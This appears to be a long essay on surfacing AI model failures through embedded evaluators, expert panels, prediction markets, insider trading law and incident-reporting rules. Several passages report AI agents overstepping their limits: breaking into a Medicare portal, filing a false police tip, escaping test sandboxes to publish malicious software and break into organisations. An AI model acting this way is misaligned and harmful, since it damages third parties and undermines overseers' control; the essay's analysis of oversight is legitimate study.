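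Anthropic started with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, in October. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto its reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

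Two reports that METR published in November show what this kind of access can add. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the speed-up at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold. Someone trading on the August report alone could not have known how narrow the margin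 was.

The public still can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another group of experts might have read it differently. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether any finding depended heavily on redacted material. A panel inside the company can therefore give D its full reasons while everybody else gets a conclusion and a description of what is missing.

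OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the training and controls meant to keep them safe. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of this work publicly as essential to the agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

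In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the programme falls short of that promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such programmes, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

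These details matter for the argument about scattered knowledge because an evaluator can ask for the test results in D's files, but the engineer's knowledge of the disabled monitor may not be in any file. He is unlikely to mention it if his employer has to be told about the conversation first.

### Objections and replies

Hayek's worry about how to choose the experts applies to the new programmes. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR has too few staff for the job and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The essay quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

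Organisers can write rules against some conflicts of interest, but friendships are harder to regulate. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, and OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that some panellists in their 24-risk Delphi may work for organisations with an interest in AI policy, and noted that they collected answers anonymously and reported them only in aggregate. This makes it harder for one person to sway the result, but it doesn't help if many panellists lean the same way.

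LEAP's results suggest that the choice of professions may matter little. In its first three waves, the institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (about 8%) showed a statistically significant difference, not far above the 5% that chance alone would produce. Individuals differed much more. When asked what share of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040 would come from drugs that AI discovered, the top quarter of experts said at least 50% and the bottom quarter said 10% or less. These differences largely average out in a panel of hundreds, but if D invited only five experts, its answer could depend on which five it chose.

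A second objection is that panellists have little to lose. A trader who is wrong about M loses money, whereas a consultant collects the same fee whether right or wrong and may prefer an answer that the client likes. Scoring members on questions that settle soon, and paying or reappointing them accordingly, would meet much of this objection. Scoring works less well for the questions where panels seem most attractive. Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 in time to affect a member's pay, or score a forecast at all if its question never settles. Conditional forecasts bring a further delay. In Wave 9, experts forecast how much cybercrime would cost in 2026 if AI progress up to 2030 turned out to be slow, and how much if it was rapid. The FBI will publish its figure for 2026 long before anyone knows which of the two forecasts to score.

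Panels can also be slow to update. The stock market singled out Morton Thiokol within minutes of the Challenger explosion, while the presidential commission took more than four months. In the summer of 2025, LEAP asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, and it didn't ask again for nine months. The scale runs up to 10, with 7 meaning a "technology of the decade" and 8 a "technology of the century". Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A market would have shown when their views changed, and perhaps what prompted the change.

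The same wave shows how quickly a forecast can go out of date. Panellists predicted how long a software task the best model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, with length measured by the time a skilled human would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. Supporters of panels can reply that panels don't have to run monthly. D could call five people on the afternoon an incident comes in. But D would first have to notice the incident, whereas a nurse could trade without waiting for D to ask.

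LEAP's first report raised a different problem, about how to interpret its numbers. The institute reported that experts gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. But it had asked them what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Readers objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability.

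Suppose panellists are asked to forecast what share of the panel will choose "rapid" to describe progress. One thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5%, or 22%. Another panellist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 22% of colleagues to choose "rapid" anyway. If the organisers penalise the squared distance between forecast and result, both do best by answering 22%, although the first puts the chance of rapid progress at 20% and the second at zero. If the organisers penalise the plain distance instead, the first panellist does best by answering 5%.

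One of the report's authors defended the design, saying it lets the institute reward accuracy on a question whose answer can't be checked independently. The institute nevertheless corrected the report's wording in November 2025 to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The scenarios also caused disagreement. In the first survey's slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. One reader thought this was close to human-level AI, while others had told the organisers that AI had already reached the scenario's level. Wave 9's forecasts also depend on what panellists understand by "slow" and "rapid", so two experts who both wrote 1% may have had quite different futures in mind. The discussion step of the IDEA protocol is meant to catch this sort of misunderstanding, but it is much easier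 to run with five people than with 339.

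## Who knows about model failures and whether they can trade

The nurse who sees M rounding doses wrongly can trade the same afternoon, but only if she recognises a fault and is free to trade. How much a market adds therefore depends on who notices failures and what stops those people from trading.

| Who | What they are likely to know | What may stop them trading |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | Logs, unreleased test results, a monitor somebody switched off | Employer's rules, possibly fraud law |
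| Contractors who test models | Behaviour before release, faults in the test set-up | Confidentiality agreements |
| Business customers | What the model did in their own systems | Contract terms, privacy of their own clients |
| Users | One or two bad answers | Not knowing whether the problem is widespread |
| Security researchers | A flaw they can reproduce | A promise to stay silent until the developer fixes it |
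| Outsiders the model affects | Something odd in their records | Not knowing that an AI model caused it |

The last group has no dealings with the developer. It matters more than one might expect, because several organisations ended up in it in 2026.

### How long incidents stayed hidden

Before dawn on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching back through billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs. Nobody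 at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it for nine days.

The government had made the breach public by 24 September, when Coker (2026) covered it in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. It apologised four days later, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and acknowledged that it should have responded better.

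In the second, odder case, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders late on 18 July, claiming to remember someone who matched a description. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Its instructions ruled out logging in or entering personal data, but not submitting forms. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police then found it in their records, marked as spam (Associated Press, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on 9 October.

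Anthropic also disclosed four break-ins by Claude models during security tests, with the following dates.

| Incident | Happened | Developer found it | Developer told those affected | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Three break-ins during tests (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
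| A fourth break-in (Anthropic) | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |

The public did not learn of the false tip for 83 days. For the first 72, as far as the published dates show, nobody knew that an AI model had sent it. The evidence was in Anthropic's logs and a police spam folder, so market prices could not have reflected it. Anthropic's staff could have traded on it only in the last 11 days. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, and the public learned of it at least 43 days later.

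No prediction market is known to have moved before either incident became public. But nobody appears to have published a systematic search for such a movement, and it isn't clear that any exchange offered a contract that either incident would have settled.

The break-ins during tests fit even less well with the idea that somebody on the spot always knows. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the company nor Irregular, the contractor whose test environments it was using, knew that the machines were online. In one test, Claude published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour, and the registry's security software removed it. The people running those systems may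 have had some evidence, but no reason to connect it with Anthropic. Claude broke into three organisations, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed.

Even a company with all the logs can overlook an incident. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, so the fourth break-in, from January, was discovered only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

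All of these incidents happened during training, testing or internal use, so none is strictly a failure of a deployed model. Customers see far more of what a released model does, and the nurse might well spot a dosing error before D does. The dates in the table therefore probably exaggerate how much developers know that others don't.

### Trading on AI launches

People with inside knowledge of AI companies seem to trade on it. In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. OpenAI has not named the employee or described the trades, according to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*.

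The same article describes an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data platform. Polymarket records its trades on a public ledger, which shows the digital wallet behind each trade but not the owner's name. Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, based on factors such as account age, trading history and bet size. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. Another new wallet made over $16,000 by betting in November 2023 that Sam Altman would return as chief executive, and never traded again.

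These patterns are suspicious, but they aren't proof. One person can open 13 wallets, someone who follows public rumours carefully might place the same bet, and a few of the many new accounts will bet heavily and win by luck. OpenAI's dismissal of its employee is firmer evidence because it followed an investigation, but no court has tested the finding, and no one has publicly linked that employee to the flagged wallets.

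In May 2026, prosecutors charged a Google engineer with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, according to Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026). They accuse him of using confidential data on Google searches to bet that the singer D4vd would be the most-searched person of 2025. Most traders had put the chance near zero, according to OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026). The engineer has not been convicted, and the bets described in the charges concerned search rankings, not AI models.

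A prediction market can reveal private information even when no real money is at stake. In May 2023, a market on Manifold, which used play money, revealed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of human extinction from AI before it was published.

These cases all concern launches, announcements, a chief executive's job or search rankings, not model failures. There are reasons to expect less trading on failures. Hundreds of employees may know a launch date, and the public enjoys betting on it. When D discovers a failure, perhaps a dozen people know at first, so D would have few suspects if a new wallet then bought the incident contract.

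Knowing that a failure happened may also be worth less than knowing that D will announce it. Suppose the engineer is certain that M has caused a serious incident, but D reports only one in four such incidents. The contract is worth 25 cents to him, but almost $1 to a colleague in the communications team who has seen the draft announcement. Still, contracts on failures are often cheap, which makes them tempting to anyone who does know. At 5 cents a contract, each dollar staked returns $20 if the contract pays out.

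### United States law and company rules

American law allows some trading on private information. A farmer may trade grain futures even though he knows more than anyone else about his own crop. Rule 180.1, which the CFTC adopted in 2011, forbids fraud and manipulation, and the agency applies it to people who trade on important private information in breach of a duty. D's engineer owes his employer such a duty. A member of the public who got a bad answer from M usually doesn't owe one. The nurse might, since her hospital may have promised D confidentiality.

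The rule's reach is unsettled. Much of the CFTC's authority over event contracts depends on whether they count as "swaps", a class of derivative that Congress put largely under the agency's control in 2010. Courts around the country disagree about this, as Debevoise lawyers explain in Law360's *How 'Swap' Fight Underpins Prediction Market Enforcement*. In November 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that sports contracts on the platform Novig are not swaps, according to Tupikova's *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules* (2026). The statutory definition refers to events with a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence. A serious incident at an AI company probably fits this definition better than most football matches do.

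A criminal trial may soon clarify the matter. Prosecutors accuse a US soldier of using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 on Polymarket. The court has left open until trial whether his contracts were swaps, and the trial was about to open in early December, according to Tupikova's *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (2026). The Google engineer asked a court in September to dismiss his case, arguing that he was just gambling, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

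Prosecutors can also use the wire fraud statute, which doesn't depend on the definition of a swap. But in 2025 a federal appeals court in New York overturned the conviction of Nathaniel Chastain, who had traded digital artworks knowing which ones his employer was about to feature on its homepage. The court held that confidential business information counts as property under the statute only if it has commercial value to the company. A launch date plausibly has such value, but it is less obvious that an embarrassing log entry does.

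Contractors face similar risks. An employee of the audit firm KPMG reportedly faces charges over Polymarket bets on companies the firm audits (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*). A contractor who tests models for D is in much the same position as an auditor.

Exchanges and employers can restrict insider trading without waiting for the courts. OpenAI forbids staff to use its confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. Kalshi bans insider trading, and in February 2026 it suspended an editor for the YouTube creator MrBeast and reported him to federal regulators. He had traded only about $4,000, according to GBH (2026), but investigators noticed his "near-perfect trading success" on unlikely outcomes. Polymarket had once been more welcoming to insiders, but by August it had referred dozens of its own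 traders to the Justice Department, according to the headline of Tupikova (2026).

### Whether insider trading helps

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, used to defend informed trading openly. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, he praised his exchange for creating a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market". In 1966, the legal scholar Henry Manne made a similar argument about company shares. If a price is meant to gather what people know, barring the people who know most from trading seems to defeat that purpose.

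In the stock market, insiders' trades have put information into prices before the official news. In a 1992 study of illegal insider trading, the economist Lisa Meulbroek found that share prices moved by an average of 3% more than expected on days when insiders traded. Almost half of the price rise before takeover announcements happened on those days.

But the engineer at D has signed a confidentiality agreement, and D would share less with its staff if it expected them to sell what they learned. Other traders also lose money to insiders they can't hope to outguess, so some leave or demand better prices. The economists Utpal Bhattacharya and Hazem Daouk found in 2002 that passing an insider trading law did not change what a country's companies paid to raise money from shareholders. The cost fell only after the first prosecution, which suggests that investors care whether the law is enforced.

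The incentive to keep quiet matters most for safety. Suppose the engineer knows that D will report an incident, and buys 10,000 contracts at 5 cents. He pays $500 and gains $9,500. If he warns everyone first and the price jumps to 90 cents, the same contracts earn him only $1,000, so the warning costs him $8,500. He also does better if he buys slowly, so that the price hardly moves until he has finished. Once he has all the contracts he wants, he has good reason to release the news, but a fault in M could hurt people before then.

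The value of insider trading to D depends on how else its managers would learn about the failure. If they would otherwise hear nothing, a suspicious price jump from 5 cents to 40 would be useful. But it would be a poor substitute for an engineer who can tell them directly that the monitor is off.

### Markets inside a company

A company can avoid much of the legal trouble by running a market for its own staff, with play money and small prizes. Nobody outside can lose money to an insider, and confidential information stays within the company.

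Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied markets of this kind at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials and energy company in *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015). Staff traded on sales, product demand and whether projects would meet their goals, among other things. At all three firms, the markets forecast better than the company's own experts. They cut the average squared error by up to 25%, which makes a typical error about 13% smaller. Google's traders overpriced outcomes that were good for Google. Such biases generally shrank as traders gained experience and the less skilled ones dropped out.

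Earlier trials had produced similar results. At Hewlett-Packard, Kay-Yut Chen and Charles Plott found that internal markets were more accurate than the official forecast in six of eight comparisons. At Siemens in the late 1990s, Gerhard Ortner ran a market on whether a software project would finish on time. The traders expected the project to miss its deadline while the firm's planning tools still indicated that it could finish on time.

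The Siemens result is the closest parallel to an AI failure, because staff knew bad news that the official plan didn't reflect. But a serious AI incident may be rarer and easier to overlook than a missed deadline. Optimism like that of Google's traders would also be more harmful in a contract on M, where too low a price could lead D to leave out safeguard S.

D could choose questions that suit the method better, such as whether the next review of its logs will find an agent reaching systems it had no permission to use. A contract on that question would settle within weeks, and the people who built the test environments might predict the result better than their managers. If Anthropic had run such a contract early in 2026, anyone who doubted that the test machines were offline would have had a reason to check.

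An internal market leaves out the nurse and the administrator, so D gets none of the local knowledge that made Hayek's argument attractive. The market also creates new private information, because any employee who sees the price of an incident contract jump to 40 cents could trade on that elsewhere. Lawyers who later sue D would want to see that price. A manager who expects these problems may prefer not to list the contract.

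### Reporting duties and whistleblowers

People who know about a failure could tell someone with the power to act. On this view, governments should require companies to report incidents and protect employees who speak up, and markets and panels are roundabout ways to get information that the law could require directly.

Events in the summer of 2026 offer some support for this. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own records two days later, and by 24 July Anthropic had found three break-ins, the earliest dating from April. The disclosure led to this search because it described what had happened, which a contract price could not have done.

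Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, developers of the models trained with the most computing power must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers theft or loss of control of a model that results in death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Finally, it includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

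The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice gives companies that sign it two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

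The two incidents at the start show how much these rules would miss. California's duty probably covered neither the Medicare breach nor the false tip, because neither caused death or injury according to public accounts. Even if it had covered them, the 15 days to report would have run from discovery. OpenAI would have had until 27 August to report the Medicare breach, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. Anthropic would have had until 13 October to report the false tip, which is after it actually told the police. A deadline can shorten the delay between discovery and reporting, but not the weeks before discovery when nobody has looked at the logs.

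Whistleblower protection addresses a different gap, where an employee knows of a danger that the company doesn't want to disclose. California's act forbids retaliation against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and it requires the largest developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. It covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. The engineer who knows about the disabled monitor may not qualify, and a contractor who tests M for D doesn't. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, is broader and includes contractors and former staff.

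D would also need a panel, a market or its own judgement to turn last year's reported incidents into a probability for next year, although a panel or market would do better with a full record. California's law gives outsiders little of that record so far, because the reports are exempt from public records requests and the first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

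## Markets with few traders

Suppose the nurse is free to trade and wants to buy 1,000 contracts on model M at 5 cents. Somebody has to sell them to her. A potential seller should ask why a stranger wants so many contracts on such an obscure event, and the most likely answer is that she knows something the seller doesn't.

### The no-trade theorem

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, turned this worry into a theorem. Suppose traders have already shared out their risks as well as they can, so nobody needs to trade for insurance or cash. Nobody enjoys risk, and everyone agrees on how to interpret evidence, though they may start from different opinions. Each trader then learns something in private. Milgrom and Stokey proved that the new information gives them no reason to trade, whatever the rules of the exchange, as long as it is common knowledge that everyone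 finds the trade acceptable. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.)

In their example, applied here to M, a test of M has five possible results and two traders each learn part of the answer. Trader A considers betting $1 at even odds that D will report an incident, and trader B would take the other side.

| Test result | Chance of this result | Chance of a report if so | What A learns | What B learns |
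|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the result is 3. A knows that it is 3 or 4 and puts the chance of a report at two-thirds. B knows that it is 2 or 3 and puts the chance of no report at two-thirds, so both find the bet attractive.

Now suppose A and B each consider what the other's willingness to bet would reveal. B would refuse the bet after result 1, when a report is 80% likely. So if A had learned "1 or 2", B's acceptance would mean that the result was 2, which is bad for A, and A would refuse. In the same way, A would refuse after result 5, so B would refuse on learning "4 or 5". A has actually learned "3 or 4", and can now work out that B will accept only if the result is 3. The chance of a report is then exactly 50%, so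 A would take a risk for no expected gain, and will refuse the bet if A dislikes risk even slightly.

Markets exist partly because few people reason this far. Other people trade because they enjoy it or want insurance, and the theorem doesn't apply to them. An election attracts many such traders, but a contract on whether D will report an incident probably attracts very few.

### Who would pay for research

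Suppose a tester would have to spend $5,000 to find out how M behaves in hospitals. Grossman and Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) considers what happens if prices reveal everything informed traders know. Everyone else could then learn the tester's findings from the price for free, so she would do better not to spend the money. But if nobody does research, the price reflects none, and somebody could profit by doing some, so the market can't settle in either state.

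Research can be profitable if the price also moves for unrelated reasons, which economists call noise. If M's contract rises, other traders can't tell whether the tester found a fault or somebody bought on a whim, so she keeps part of her advantage. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, more noise attracts just enough informed traders to leave the price as informative as before. The price becomes more informative if research is cheaper or better, or if traders are more willing to take risks. The exact offset between noise and informed trading depends on the model's assumptions about risk and probability, but it suggests that D shouldn't want to keep amateurs out.

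Grossman and Stiglitz also argued that markets whose prices reveal a lot of information will tend to be thin, because almost everyone in them believes the same thing. Low volume therefore does not prove that a price is bad. But volume can also be low because nobody has researched the question, and it can be hard for an outsider to tell which explanation is correct.

A market on M might attract little noise trading. *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (Works in Progress, 2024) divides traders into savers, gamblers and "sharps", who trade to profit from better analysis. Savers stay away because shares and bonds tend to grow in value, whereas gains and losses in a prediction market sum to zero before fees. Gamblers prefer quick results. In late March 2024, people had bet £5,190 on who would win Wimbledon that summer, but £227,421 on a match then in progress at a minor tournament in Naples.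 That leaves the sharps, who are reluctant to trade with one another.

The essay also wrongly predicted that prediction markets would not grow much beyond their size at the time. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) puts trading from January 2024 to March 2026 at $28.4 billion on Polymarket and $24.4 billion on Kalshi. But most of Kalshi's growth came from sports, so the essay's account of who trades has held up better than its forecast.

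### How insiders widen the spread

A market maker willing to deal with anyone would give the nurse a seller, but it would lose money to her and have to recover the loss from someone else. In *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, Glosten and Milgrom (1985) showed how this produces a spread between the market maker's buying and selling prices, even if running the business costs nothing.

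Suppose public information puts the chance of a report at 5%. Some customers know whether D will report, and the rest buy or sell at random. A purchase is therefore slight evidence that a report is coming. To break even, the market maker has to set its selling price at the probability of a report given that somebody wants to buy, and its buying price at the probability given that somebody wants to sell.

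| Share of customers who know the answer | Market maker buys at | Market maker sells at |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.1 cents | 6.0 cents |
| 50% | 1.7 cents | 13.6 cents |
| 90% | 0.3 cents | 50 cents |

With half the customers informed, an ordinary buyer pays 13.6 cents for a contract worth 5 cents based on public information. Many would leave, which raises the informed share and widens the spread again. This is adverse selection, in which the customers most eager to trade are the ones the market maker least wants. Glosten and Milgrom found that if insiders are too numerous or too well informed, trading can stop altogether. It then resumes only when the insiders leave or their information comes out some other way, because there are no trades to reveal it.

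The table shows only the first trade. In the bottom row, a single purchase raises the market maker's estimate from 5% to 50%, so insiders' trades also inform the market maker quickly. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) argues that the simple rule that more insiders mean a wider spread needs modifying when the spread is tracked over time.

Contracts on unlikely events are already expensive to trade. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* examined 600 Polymarket contracts in early 2026. For contracts priced between 40 and 60 cents, the typical distance from the midpoint to the best available offer was about 4% of the price. Below 10 cents, it was 13% to 18%. A contract with a midpoint of 5 cents would therefore cost 5.65 to 5.9 cents to buy, so someone who puts the true chance at 5.5% would expect to lose money by buying it. Insiders may not be the cause of this gap,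 but it makes small errors in cheap contracts unprofitable to correct.

### Hanson's market maker

Glosten and Milgrom's market maker has to break even on every trade. Hanson's remedy is the market scoring rule that the nurse, the administrator and the engineer used earlier, in which an automated market maker may lose a sponsor's money, up to a limit fixed in advance. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson 2007) sets out the logarithmic version that researchers usually discuss.

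Let *y* be the number of Yes contracts that traders hold and *n* the number of No contracts. The program keeps track of

C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

and charges each trader the value of C after the trade minus its value before. The price of a Yes contract at any moment is

price = e^(y/b) ÷ (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

The price is 50 cents when *y* equals *n* and rises as people buy Yes. The sponsor chooses *b*, a sum of money that determines how much trading it takes to move the price.

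Suppose the market opens at 50 cents with *y* and *n* both zero, so that C is b ln 2. Traders become certain that D will report, and buy Yes contracts until the price is almost $1. By then *y* is so large that C is almost equal to *y*. Traders have paid *y* − b ln 2 and will collect *y*, so the sponsor loses b ln 2. With *b* at $10,000, that is $6,931, and the loss can't be larger however many people trade. Hanson showed that the sponsor's cost depends only on the first price, the last price and the outcome.

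For a rare event, 50 cents is a poor opening price. The first trader could move the price to 5 cents and make $6,419 if D reported nothing, and the sponsor would have paid that money to learn only that serious incidents are uncommon. Hanson advises opening at the sponsor's own best estimate, which minimises the expected cost. If the sponsor opens at 2 cents and 2% is the right starting estimate, the expected loss can't exceed about $980. But the worst-case loss rises to b ln 50, or $39,120, which the sponsor loses if D does report an incident and traders have already pushed the price to almost $1.

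Chen and Pennock (2012) point out in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* that because the sponsor expects to lose money, traders as a group can expect to make money, which avoids the no-trade theorem. Hanson (2003) notes in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that the method also works with a single trader, as an ordinary scoring rule that pays one forecaster for accuracy.

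Chen and Pennock also proved that if two market makers have the same worst-case loss, neither can be easier to trade with than the other at every price. Hanson's is relatively easy to trade with near 50 cents, while another they describe is easier near zero and $1 and so may suit a contract like the one on M. But they assumed that the market opens at even odds, and a sponsor of that contract would want to avoid opening there.

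### Whether it pays to investigate M

Suppose *b* is $10,000, the price is 2 cents, and a trader knows that the right probability is 5%. To move the price to 5 cents, she buys 9,474 Yes contracts. They cost

10,000 × ln(0.98 ÷ 0.95) = $311

or about 3.3 cents each on average. If D reports an incident, she gains $9,163. If not, she loses the $311. Her expected gain is 5% of $9,474, minus $311, which is about $163.

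That is good pay for someone who already knows the answer, like the nurse, though she'd lose her stake 19 times out of 20. A tester who still has to find the answer would be poorly paid, because she can't know beforehand that her work will justify 5%. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that it will, and a three-in-four chance that it will lower her estimate to 1%. (These average 2%, as they should if the opening price was right.) Correcting the price from 2 cents to 1 cent has an expected gain of only $31, so before she starts, she expects to make about $64.

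For the tester to break even on a $5,000 investigation, *b* would have to be about $780,000, and the sponsor would have to be able to cover a worst-case loss of about $3 million. Raising the price to 5 cents would take $24,000, which the tester would lose 19 times out of 20, and few independent testers could afford that.

The sponsor's expected loss to her is $5,000, the same as her expected gain. D could instead pay her $5,000 directly and get a written report explaining what she found. But with a market, D wouldn't have to decide beforehand which tester was any good, and the market would pay only for work that moved the price. This matters most when D has no idea who might know something.

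Conditional contracts pay even less because of the refunds. If there is a one-in-four chance that D will release M without safeguard S, a trader who corrects the "without S" price from 2 cents to 5 can expect to gain about $41 instead of $163. Traders therefore do the least research on options that D is unlikely to choose, including those that D has wrongly ruled out.

### How thin real markets are

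Most prediction markets attract little trading. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) examined 802,863 markets that opened between January 2023 and May 2026. Trading over a market's lifetime averaged $84,404, but the median was $3,542, and almost a third of the markets never reached $1,000. The busiest 1% accounted for 62.4% of all trading.

Trading is spread just as unevenly among traders. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the most active 1% of digital wallets accounted for 79.2% of the money traded. A market with high volume may therefore still depend on a few people.

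Dan Schwarz's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (Asterisk, 2026) is the most useful study for this question. Schwarz built Google's current internal prediction market and was later chief technology officer of Metaculus. He now runs FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting, so he has a commercial interest in an alternative to markets.

He took every market on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to 8 March 2026, about 194,000 of them, and added a sample of older Kalshi markets for comparison. He removed categories such as sport, cryptocurrency prices, entertainment and weather, which left 13,500. AI tools then sorted these by how somebody might use them, and he kept 6,797 as potentially useful, of which 5,703 had settled. "Useful" is his own judgement, and he excluded elections because he doubted that the odds would change what anyone did.

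| What the markets track | Markets | Total traded | Median market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks such as wars and bank failures | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | $82,000 |
| Government policy | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | $30,000 in 2025 |
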